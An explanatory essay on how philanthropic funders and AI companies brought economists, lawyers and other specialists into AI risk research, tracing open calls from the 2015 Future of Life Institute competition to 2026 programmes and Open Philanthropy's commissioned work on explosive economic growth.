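# How Funders and AI Companies Recruited Other Disciplines into AI Risk Research

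## Did the questions or the newcomers come first?

AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI could cause very large-scale harm, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, and of what might prevent it. It began with a few philosophers, computer scientists and writers on internet forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at any mental task. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute had turned by 2005 to the danger such a system might pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same decade, and a wider group debated the subject on LessWrong, a shared blog. Only a minority of people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research.

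MIRI raised only about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Oxford institute had about £700,000 a year, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 survey by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave engineers their own research programme, a list of five technical problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that paper as the point where the philosophers' worries became a research agenda. Today the field also employs economists, lawyers, security specialists and social scientists, whose disciplines had little part in the early debates.

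Funders and companies may have decided that questions about economic growth, liability or espionage mattered, and then paid people to answer them. Or economists and lawyers may have come for their own reasons and taught the field to ask new questions. Which happened first affects how much their presence proves. If a foundation picks a question and hires an economist to work on it, the economist's interest is weak evidence that the question was a good one. The evidence is stronger if the economist came without being paid or asked.

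### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it changed its name, it also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join, though Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money.

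Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest last updated on 1 November 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for AI safety at $409 million. It lists $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $10 million for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, gave about $7 million that year, but it matters more for the early grants competition it ran in 2015 with a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. Many of these figures are best guesses and some of the money may be counted twice, but that can't explain so large an imbalance. Because Coefficient Giving gives several times as much as any other funder, its written priorities carry unusual weight.

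AI companies make grants as well as paying salaries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million with money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others. Two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, fund university research through a programme called AI Forge. When funders pool their money, it is harder to tell whose question a researcher is answering.

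### The competing accounts

An agenda here means the set of questions that a funder, company or field treats as worth paying for and working on, as seen in its documents and spending. On the *agenda-first account*, the agenda changed first, and that change brought in the newcomers. This would usually happen through *commissioned recruitment*, which means hiring or funding people from another discipline to answer a question the payer has already stated.

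Open Philanthropy meant to work this way. In 2015, before it had an AI programme, its survey listed research in "law, ethics, economics, and policy" among the things a philanthropist could fund. A year later, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to study the subject and proposed fellowships for "pipeline building", though he saw few grants ready to make. The organisation also studied how to grow a field. In *New Report on Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at eight cases, including bioethics and the conservative legal movement, and was particularly interested in those where philanthropists had tried to grow a young field. Coefficient Giving (2025) later wrote that it had "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015, "seven years before ChatGPT". That is a funder's account of its own success,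 and an intention to bring people in does not show that they came because of it.

In the *newcomer-first account*, people arrive for reasons of their own and then change the agenda. The early history gives this some support, because in 2015 the newcomer was the funder, Open Philanthropy. Its staff had been talking to MIRI since 2011 and recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one particular risk. They also took advice from Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu, who suggested that the effect of advanced AI on relations between states, including nuclear deterrence, might be among the most serious and least studied dangers. So the questions Open Philanthropy later paid others to answer came partly from researchers who were there before it began funding the work.

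A third possibility is a *common cause*, an outside event that changes the agenda and draws in newcomers at the same time. The obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Campos and Schiff describe a movement that shifted much of its attention from technical work to policy and governance after the release. In their account, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy and governance while many interested people arrived. Anyone looking only at the 2023 grants would see money followed by people, and might conclude that the money drew them in. Cases of recruitment before November 2022 are more informative because ChatGPT can't have caused them, although earlier advances in AI may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

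A question can also attract a researcher who then changes it, so influence can run in both directions. The pattern need not be the same everywhere. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of events in the field, shows that money and research attention rarely arrived together. Money came first in some areas and research in others.

### Four dates

To tell the accounts apart, one needs four dates for each case:

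1. when the payer wrote the question down;
2. when the payer offered money or a job;
3. when the first output appeared;
4. when the payer's agenda changed in a way traceable to that output.

"Traceable" is the hardest condition to meet. It would be enough if the payer cited the finding in its next strategy document or used it to justify a new line of spending, but not if the payer's next action merely resembled what the researcher concluded.

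In an invented case, a foundation publishes a note in March 2018 asking how insurers should price the risk of a rare AI catastrophe. In January 2019 it offers a two-year grant to an actuary who has published only on flood insurance. In June 2020 the actuary publishes a first paper on AI, arguing that no private insurer could bear the loss. In February 2021 the foundation cites the paper in a new strategy, which replaces the question about premiums with one about how governments could act as insurers of last resort.

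| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-first | Actuaries write nothing on AI catastrophe before March 2018, and this one starts only after January 2019 | A talk on the subject by the same actuary in 2016 |
| Newcomer-first | An actuary publishes on AI in 2017 without the foundation's money, and the note of March 2018 draws on that work | No trace of actuaries' work or advice in the note |
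| Common cause | After a costly AI failure in late 2017, the foundation writes its note and actuaries with no offer from it also take up the subject | Only actuaries with grants take it up |
| Both directions | The note comes before the actuary's work on AI, and the strategy of February 2021 follows from the paper | A strategy that stays the same, or changes for unrelated reasons |

As told, the case fits the agenda-first account up to June 2020 and influence in both directions after that. Without the strategy of February 2021, it would be a plain commission in which the foundation asked, the actuary answered, and the list of questions stayed the same. The list would also have stayed the same if the paper had only persuaded the foundation that premiums should be higher, because the foundation would have changed its belief about a question already on the list. Funders often report that research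 changed their minds, which is easy to mistake for a change of agenda.

A missing fourth date is harder to interpret because companies publish little about how they choose research topics. An economist may have changed a company's plans without leaving any public record.

### Why order in time is not proof of cause

Even a complete set of dates in the right order leaves some doubt about which came first, partly because funders talk to experts before they write anything. In the months before Karnofsky's 2016 post, his team asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers to talk, and 25 did. Before Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey, its staff published notes of talks with three senior computer scientists, paused their inquiry to attend a conference on the subject, and then read the Future of Life Institute's research priorities. The institute's call for proposals already included labour-market forecasting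 and legal liability. An idea in a funder's document may therefore be older than the document and have come from someone else.

How much this weakens the agenda-first account depends on who took part in the conversations. The 25 researchers in Karnofsky's count all came from AI and machine learning, so the conversations may well have shaped the technical agenda, but they are not evidence that economists or lawyers helped shape the agendas for their own fields. Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" of close advisers and fellow members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. An echo chamber would make the agenda worse, and would also make it less likely that outside disciplines had produced it.

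Funders also anticipate growing interest in AI risk. Karnofsky expected that many people would become intensely aware of the risks once *transformative AI* was close, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In its 2015 survey, Coefficient Giving had raised the same idea as an objection to its own plans, noting that others might do the most important work when the danger was nearer, making early efforts redundant. A funder who expects many economists to enter the field can therefore write the question in advance and still have done little to bring them in, at most making them arrive sooner.

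Some of the newcomers would have come anyway. Campos and Schiff explain the problem using the example of a researcher called Alice. Her grant's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and that difference may be small if ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research. They report a similar, real dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics hold that the grant helped speed up AI development, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere or raised it a little earlier.

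Grant recipients sometimes estimate what they would have done without the money. Bryce Cai, a start-up founder with a background in chemistry and mathematics, had already concluded that AI safety was among the most pressing problems he could work on when he won a grant to change career. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* reports his estimate that he would have made the move several months later without it. This is one person's guess on a funder's website, but by his account the grant affected the timing of his move far more than its direction. The programme favours applicants for whom its money "would make a difference", and may turn down those with equivalent support from elsewhere. That rule selects people who are short of funds, whether or not they were already thinking about AI.

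Better evidence would come from checking whether rejected applicants worked on the question anyway, and whether disciplines that no funder recruited took it up at the same time as the recruited ones. If researchers leave the subject when their grants end, they were probably staying because of the money.

### Outsiders and credentialed insiders

All of this assumes that we can recognise a newcomer, but staff pages don't distinguish *outsiders* from *credentialed insiders*. An outsider is a researcher whose earlier published work was not about AI risk. A credentialed insider was already concerned with AI risk and holds or acquires a qualification in another discipline.

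Funders have deliberately helped insiders gain credentials. Coefficient Giving said it would consider applicants such as someone who wants to attend law school in order to work in government on policy for the long-term future, and a software engineer seeking security certificates to join an organisation that works on catastrophic risk. The funder, whose programme passed to the training organisation BlueDot Impact in September 2026, was especially interested in people who had "deeply engaged" with such risks. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes an earlier part of this path, in which a student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and chooses a career accordingly. It counts career advice among the practices that hold the community together.

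Suppose that student goes to law school in 2017 and starts writing about AI liability in 2021. A count of degrees would record a new lawyer in the field in 2021, and a reader might take this as a sign that the legal profession had begun to take AI risk seriously. But the student was already concerned about AI risk before law school, and the question came from the field. Mistaking what is mostly an exchange within the field for the arrival of outsiders can support either account. It can make a funder's call look powerful, because lawyers appear soon after it, or make newcomers look influential, because a "lawyer" soon helps to set the agenda.

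Cecil Abungu is closer to a real outsider. His subject was constitutional law until a grant in early 2020 gave him a year to move into AI governance, half of it at what is now the Institute for Law & AI and half at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. A second grant, in late 2021, supported a Cambridge doctorate on law and AI. The programme's published criteria ask applicants to explain how their plans could reduce catastrophic risk, and if the same was true in 2020, he had some interest in the subject before he was funded. The first grant paid for exploration, and the funder did not commission him to work on a particular question.

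Checking someone's publication record is thus only the first step in finding out whether they were already an insider. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. Much of the evidence of earlier involvement will therefore be in forum posts, fellowships and student groups, which a search of law reviews or economics journals would miss.

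## Open calls for proposals, from 2015 to 2026

An open call is a published request for proposals that states topics, eligibility rules and sums of money. Open calls help date an agenda because the funder publishes its questions and its offer at about the same time. They also recruit in stages. People in other disciplines learn from the list of topics that a funder wants their skills, but the eligibility rules exclude some of them before they apply. Whether a professor can put other work aside depends on the size of the grant. Reviewers then choose among the applicants.

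### The Future of Life Institute's competition of 2015

The first formal call in the field came out of a three-day conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's Oxford institute and Max Tegmark drafted a list of research questions with input from the attendees. They published it in 2016 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It has four headings for economics: forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, disruption in markets such as finance and insurance, policies to limit the harm, and better measures of prosperity than GDP per head. The legal questions include liability, autonomous weapons and privacy. They wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the car makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Under security,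 they asked how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating an AI system.

Musk pledged his $10 million after the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) dates the call to 22 January and the first payments to 1 September, so the questions were written more than seven months before the programme paid anyone to answer them. Some of the questions came from outside the institute. The economics passage draws on published work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT researchers who study technology and jobs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Brynjolfsson sat on its scientific advisory board and led an open letter on the digital economy by economists and business leaders. At least one economist was therefore close to the institute before it had grants to give.

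The terms suited people who already had academic jobs. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects of up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy. A professor could spend the money on a project during a sabbatical or on a teaching buyout, which pays a university to release someone from a course. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted people to enter areas that were new to them. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", but it accepted work on near-term problems that might be a first step toward such research.

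Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for a total of $105 million. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners. The reported total awarded is about $7 million in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, $7.1 million in the annual report, and $6.5 million on the institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The 37 awards itemised in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. Seven of the awards correspond closely to the questions on economics, law, professional ethics and security.

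| Question on the 2015 list | Funded project | Lead | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which policies would limit the harm from automation? | Tax and subsidy policy on the way to a fully automated economy | Michael Webb, economist | $76,318 |
| Which jobs will machines take over? | A one-day summit on AI and the future of work | Moshe Vardi, computer scientist | $69,000 |
| Which markets could AI disrupt? | Trading algorithms and the stability of the financial system | Michael Wellman, computer scientist | $200,000 |
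| Who is liable when an autonomous system does harm? | Liability for autonomous artificial agents | Peter Asaro, philosopher of technology | $116,974 |
| What is meaningful human control over a weapon? | A framework for such control and a database of weapons | Heather Roff, political scientist | $136,918 |
| What part should computer scientists play in AI ethics? | A code of ethics for AI research | Michael Wooldridge, computer scientist | $125,000 |
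| How can one prevent manipulation of AI systems? | Software that tests learning systems for weaknesses | Benjamin Rubinstein, computer scientist | $98,532 |

The call put economic and legal questions to many researchers, but of the seven leads who won money to answer them, four were computer scientists, one was an economist and none was a lawyer. Roff planned to include lawyers, but as team members alongside diplomats and roboticists. The institute had expected to spend about 15% of the money on law, ethics and economics. The research projects led by Webb, Wellman, Asaro, Roff and Wooldridge received about 10%. Including three projects in which computer scientists tried to build moral rules into software raises the share to about 20%.

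Webb is the clearest case of an economist answering a listed question. In a highly automated economy, more people may need support, which would mean higher taxes on those who still earn. Higher taxes discourage effort, and technological progress depends on human effort, so progress could weaken the incentive for further progress. Webb proposed to work out which path of taxes and subsidies would serve society best during the transition. By 2019 Webb was working with the Stanford economist Nick Bloom and others on the economic consequences of AI, a project among Stanford HAI's *2019 Seed Grant Recipients*. Because a different funder supported this later work, it doesn't show whether the first grant drew Webb to the subject or Webb was already interested in it.

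Roff's project fits the agenda-first account less well, because the institute had listed a question that diplomats were already asking. Governments and other organisations had taken up the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks on autonomous weapons without settling what it meant. They wanted further work on it, and Roff proposed the project in response.

Some of the money went to people who already worked on AI risk. Russell, who had helped to write the list, won the largest project grant, and Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. The grants they led made up more than a quarter of the total.

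### How reviewers changed the outcome

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money because it saw more good proposals than the Future of Life Institute could pay for. It hoped to support experts from varied backgrounds and widen the range of approaches. Two years later, in the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the funding cut-off before the extra money arrived.

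Dario Amodei, an adviser who joined the review panel, argued that 11 proposals should advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants, making up about a tenth of the winners. Staff believed, though they weren't certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without his support.

According to the same review, eight grants went to people or organisations within the effective altruism community who would probably have pursued similar work anyway. Six went to projects on policy and strategy, and staff thought it somewhat likely that at least some would have happened without the call. Staff had also become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety while continuing work the researchers had already planned. Calls encourage such proposals because applicants can reword a proposal much more easily than they can change a research programme.

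The grants may have been too small to change much. Many of the three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. This was partly because the institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because applying seemed like too much work for the money.

The call may have had more influence on other funders. A programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter that accompanied the 2015 list. Russell then argued for wording similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls. Such wording could bring a private funder's questions to researchers who had never heard of that funder. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over government calls than it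 had thought.

The Future of Life Institute had said it expected later competitions to concentrate on whatever proved most successful. Its second round, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, focused on technical research, moving away from the economists and lawyers the first list had addressed. It is unclear whether the results of the 2015 projects influenced this change.

### Economists' methods, a funder's question

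By 2023 language models were in wide use, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know how they would affect the world within a few years. Its *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, largely drafted by staff member Ajeya Cotra, starts from the observation that experts disagreed about this. Anyone could apply. The suggested projects include opinion polls, interviews with companies that use the models, expert forecasts, and collections of economic data such as AI revenues and real interest rates.

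The first suggestion is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers give some workers access to an AI product, withhold it from others and compare their output. Open Philanthropy cited two earlier experiments. In 2022, the software company GitHub had found that its coding assistant cut the time for a programming task from about two hours to one. In 2023, a group led from Harvard Business School had found that consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but others worse. People outside the field had begun this kind of research before the funder asked for more. The interest that spread after new AI products appeared, the common cause discussed earlier, explains the timing of this research at least as well as the call does.

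Good Ventures' *Ali Merali — Economics Research on AI Model Scaling Effects* records a grant of $54,650 in July 2024 for a series of trials on how much a model's scale affects people's performance on economically relevant tasks. The call suggested measuring the effect of having access to a model. Merali made a narrower proposal to compare models of different sizes, which is more useful to forecasters because they can use the relationship between scale and performance to estimate what a model not yet built might do. The funder supplied the general question and business researchers had shown the method, but Merali chose to study scale.

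Open Philanthropy closed the call in May 2024 after committing $2 million. A call that size can fund a few dozen experiments like Merali's, but it can't do much to change what a discipline studies.

### Calls that begin from a premise

Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, is stricter about purpose. It covers six areas, including law, company policy and international agreements, but excludes work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. This rule selects applicants by the scale of harm they want to study, not by discipline, so a lawyer could apply to study liability for an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic, but could not apply to study discrimination by hiring software.

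Other terms favour people who are already established. The funder prefers initial grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, and wants a project leader who has a record of good research and works at or with a research institution. It makes exceptions for unusually promising and well-defined projects. It directs individuals who want to change career to a separate programme, and suggests that smaller projects try other funders first. A law school with a centre for technology policy could apply easily, but a law professor working alone would probably need partners.

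The funder also said that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve an applicant's chances. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, has a reading list that includes Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century and Cotra's argument that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI taking over. Both writers worked for the funder. The advice comes with an assurance that many strong applicants will disagree with most of the funder's staff, who also disagree with one another.

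Longview Philanthropy went further in setting out its beliefs. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, states three propositions that the funder considers plausible:

1. transformative AI could let a small group gain extreme control over everyone else;
2. key steps towards this could happen within five years;
3. such a world might be very hard to escape.

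Longview's call then lists twelve areas of work, including the political economy of a world in which AI earns much of the income. Governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them, and Longview wants economists and others to examine whether AI revenue would have the same effect. Grants typically run from $100,000 to $2 million a year. A separate track pays individuals, usually for about three months. For this track, the call mentions academics in law, economics and political science who want a sabbatical or release from teaching, as well as former soldiers, civil servants and investigative journalists.

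A short grant of this kind makes it easier to try a subject, because the economist keeps the university post and can go back to other work after a term. But Longview asks every applicant for career funding to explain in 200 words why they want to work on the topic, and looks for people who "commit to high-impact work" on it. The funding therefore suits outsiders who are already half persuaded. Someone with a suitable skill but no opinion about AI and power would find the form harder to fill in.

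The change since 2015 is clearest in the treatment of weapons. The institute's list had included the question of what meaningful human control should mean, and Roff won a grant to study it. In 2026 Longview wrote that it was less interested in current issues of that kind than in future systems that might let very few people command an army. A researcher like Roff could still apply, but would have to reframe the project around those future systems.

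Coefficient Giving and Longview judge applications in much the same way. Five of their criteria have identical headings, including "theory of change" (how the work will bring about the desired result) and cost-effectiveness. Both funders also want "reasoning transparency" (showing how one reached a conclusion and how sure one is of it) and value *scope sensitivity* (caring about a problem in proportion to its size). These criteria are reasonable, but a tax economist may have to look up terms that someone from the effective altruism movement will recognise at once.

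In a third kind of call, funders pay other people to do the recruiting. Under its capacity-building programme, Open Philanthropy offered money for courses, events and groups that bring people into work on AI risk, including people from outside computer science. Its hypothetical examples include a retreat for law students interested in AI risks and a conference where economists would use the tools of their discipline to think rigorously about transformative AI. Unlike the law students, the economists would not need to be interested in AI risk already, so the conference could expose the funder's assumptions to people trained to question them, depending on whom the organisers invited.

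### Calls with other starting points

Schmidt Sciences lets economists help choose the questions for *AI at Work*, which offers up to $200,000 to early-career economists and other quantitative social scientists, including graduate students, for experiments on AI in the workplace. Its priorities for 2026 are what happens to workers displaced by AI and how AI affects scientific productivity. Five partners contributed to that agenda and are helping to find applicants. They include the economists Danielle Li and Heidi Williams, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, which promotes randomised trials in poverty research, and Brynjolfsson, whose work had informed the 2015 list.

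The programme responds to a shortage of good field experiments, and applicants need no view about catastrophe. The 18 projects it chose in 2025 include studies of pharmacies in Kenya, public procurement in Chile and workers with hearing impairments. Economists help shape the programme's questions as advisers and also apply to answer them. They have kept to questions typical of labour and development economics. This suggests that a funder can recruit economists readily by letting them set part of the agenda, but that they will not necessarily study the dangers that worry Longview or Coefficient Giving.

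In 2026 Coefficient Giving sought proposals linking global health and wellbeing to the possibility that AI will transform the world. Its *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* acknowledges that most of its own work on health and economic growth takes no account of that possibility. The programme officer Deena Mousa wrote that global health philanthropy had usually assumed the future would resemble the past. Applicants could propose, for example, to help poorer countries prepare for labour market disruption. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice to its academics, lists a budget of $10–30 million and a deadline of 21 August 2026. It says the call aims to bring new voices into the field and is not for new AI tools that improve health.

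In this case, the agenda moved from one part of Coefficient Giving to another before the funder issued a call asking specialists in health and development to take it up. One of the topics is how Coefficient Giving should change its own grants and its methods for comparing their value. If it adopted a specialist's answer, that would meet the test of a traceable change in the agenda, which few of the earlier calls invited.

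The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a government call, is a weak check on these private lists. A public body answers to different people than private funders do, but much of the project's backing comes from organisations that already fund or build AI. If its topics resemble those of private funders, the resemblance isn't independent confirmation that the questions are good.

### Selection by premise

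Critics see a risk that such calls mainly find people who already agree with the funder. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that how the field builds a community and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other. Prize competitions are one of the practices they examine, and their argument extends to calls for proposals, in which the funder also sets the question and judges the answers. If a funder selects people who share its premises, their research will tend to take those premises for granted, and the funder may read the growing literature as support for them.

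Transformer, an online publication about AI, makes the related criticism that the field is insular. It says the same people move between jobs at funders, non-profits and companies, share offices and sometimes marry, so a few ideas can dominate the field's priorities. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by taking apart its inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in that area, wrote in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need recipients.

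Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. The criticism is somewhat more credible because it goes against the funder's interest, and the funder evidently tolerates it. The evidence is mostly about technical researchers, though, and about hiring through friends. An open call partly remedies such hiring, because strangers can answer it. Transformer describes something closer to how grants are made without a call.

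Funders can reply that their lists were open-ended. The institute accepted any project that would make AI more robust or beneficial, including projects its list did not name. Coefficient Giving would consider exceptional governance proposals outside its six areas. Longview expected its understanding to prove "incomplete and partly wrong", and hoped that researchers from other disciplines would bring ideas it had not thought of. Funders also have to choose, and one with no view of what matters could not rank its applications. A medical charity that pays for malaria research does not have to give equal money to people who think malaria is unimportant.

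The reply is right that applicants have a choice, but the calls are less open than they sound. Longview says it is less likely to fund proposals outside its twelve areas. More importantly, applicants are invited to suggest other answers to the same problem, or other parts of it. The governance call does let them examine how strong the evidence is for an important claim about risk, or argue that a popular policy would not work, so a sceptical economist could do useful work under it. But an economist who thought the whole subject a distraction would have little reason to apply, and the funder would probably never hear the argument.

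When a call selects applicants who accept its premise, the participation of an economist or a lawyer is weaker evidence that the question is a good one, because the call has filtered out many who might have objected to it. The research may still be right. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants could show how strong the filter is, but Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals of 2015. The closest substitute is its finding that eight of the 37 grants had gone to people inside the effective altruism community. Most of the grants therefore went to people outside it, mainly computer scientists at universities, which suggests that the first call's filter was fairly loose. The later calls, with their propositions and reading lists, probably have a tighter one.

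Coefficient Giving closed the governance call on 25 January 2026, though it expected its giving in the area to keep growing that year. It said it wanted its staff to spend more time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps" that might be critical for a safe transition to transformative AI. It thought it would probably open other governance calls, but had not decided when. Until it does, a lawyer with an idea that isn't on a funder's list has one fewer place to send it, and the search for projects starts from the staff's own view of what is missing. It will also be harder to establish who thought of a question first, because approaching researchers privately leaves no dated public list.

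## Open Philanthropy asks economists about explosive growth

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy published a staff member's report on whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster. The report linked to reviews by economists the funder had approached, including one who thought such growth very unlikely. Readers can therefore see how the funder responded when outsiders disagreed with it.

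### From a date to a growth rate

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive because the date affects how it divides its money. The larger AI's effect on society and the sooner it comes, the stronger the case for spending on AI risk rather than on another cause, such as global health. Because a change on the scale of the industrial revolution is hard to date, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by economic growth in a draft report. It would make gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by about 20–30% a year. Cotra put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

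Cotra's definition of transformative AI was a growth rate, so economists could in principle refute the forecast without knowing anything about computers. They could do so if they had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100. Karnofsky prompted a colleague, Tom Davidson, to find out whether they had such reasons. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) set the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year.

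| | 3% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for output to double | 23 years | 2.6 years |
| Output after 10 years | 1.3 times as large | 14 times as large |
| Output after 25 years | 2.1 times as large | 700 times as large |

Davidson had a degree in physics and philosophy, not economics, and had worked as a data scientist at a start-up, according to *Tom Davidson*, a profile by his later employer Forethought. Open Philanthropy therefore gave the economic question to one of its own staff and brought in economists mainly to check the answer.

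Most economists who forecast growth to 2100 had not considered explosive growth. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, from 2018, experts expected income per head to grow by 2.1% a year on average, and none gave growth above 6% even a 10% chance. The survey included growth figures only from 1900 onwards and no information about AI. The experts rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10.

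### How AI could speed up growth

Growth has accelerated before. By rough estimates, the world economy's growth rate took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few centuries to reach 3%. David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to 12,000 years of such data and got 2043 as the most likely date for explosive growth to begin. Davidson did not trust this forecast, because Roodman's model assumes that more output leads to more people. In rich countries that stopped being true around 1880, when families began to have fewer children even as they grew richer.

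To see why the number of people matters, take a standard growth model, in which output depends on technology (A), capital such as machines and buildings (K), and labour (L):

output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a later review that Open Philanthropy supported, also gives labour a weight of 0.7. With that weight, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23%, because there are no extra workers to use them. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with laptops. The first billion make many people more productive, but after ten billion, another billion would hardly help anyone.

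Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, since one could build a second copy of every factory. The copies would need no new technology, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Better ideas raise output further.

New ideas come from research, and they are getting harder to find. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom and colleagues analysed American data, which imply that each 1% improvement in technology requires about 3% more research effort to keep progress going at the same speed. An economy can use extra output to build machines, but extra output no longer leads to more people, so the number of researchers limits research effort. This fits the steady growth of about 2% a year per head in the richest countries. It also suggests that growth will slow as population growth does. Davidson put the probability of this slowdown at about 40%.

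Now suppose that AI systems can do any job a person can do. Businesses can build more of them out of profits, so labour becomes something that the economy accumulates, just as it accumulates capital. The steps are then:

1. Doubling the machines and the AI workers doubles output with existing technology.
2. Research effort doubles too, which is enough to support a level of technology about 25% higher.
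3. Output therefore becomes 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as large.
4. The economy has two and a half times as much to invest but only twice as many machines and AI workers, so the next doubling takes less time.

The argument still holds with some shortages. If land or energy were so scarce that doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by only 60% with existing technology, total output would just double (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), which is the break-even point. With any tighter shortage, growth would not accelerate in this model.

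Growth could be very fast even without new ideas, if AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, growth would pass 30% a year if the world invested about 20% of its output, in line with past saving rates in Western countries. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and the amount of computation a brain does is a rough guess.

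All these results depend on AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, including scientific research and running factories. With such AI, most of the standard models Davidson examined lead to explosive growth for realistic parameter values.

### When some of the work stays slow

The most important objection is that if AI can do almost all work but not quite all of it, the remaining work will limit output. Davidson's example is a cheese sandwich, which takes three steps: making the bread, making the cheese and putting them together. Suppose the first two take a person nine minutes and the last takes one. If a machine now does the first two instantly, the person can make ten sandwiches in the time that one used to take, but improving the machine further won't increase that number. In the same way, if 90% of all work took no time and the other 10% took as long as before, output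 could rise at most tenfold.

A tenfold rise in output would still transform the world, and at 30% growth a year it would take almost nine years. But when Davidson estimated the probability of explosive growth, he counted only growth that lasted more than ten years, which would make output about 14 times as large. If only 5% of the work stayed slow, output could rise up to twentyfold, and growth could continue at that rate for 11 years. A forecast of explosive growth can therefore depend on whether AI takes over 90% or 95% of work.

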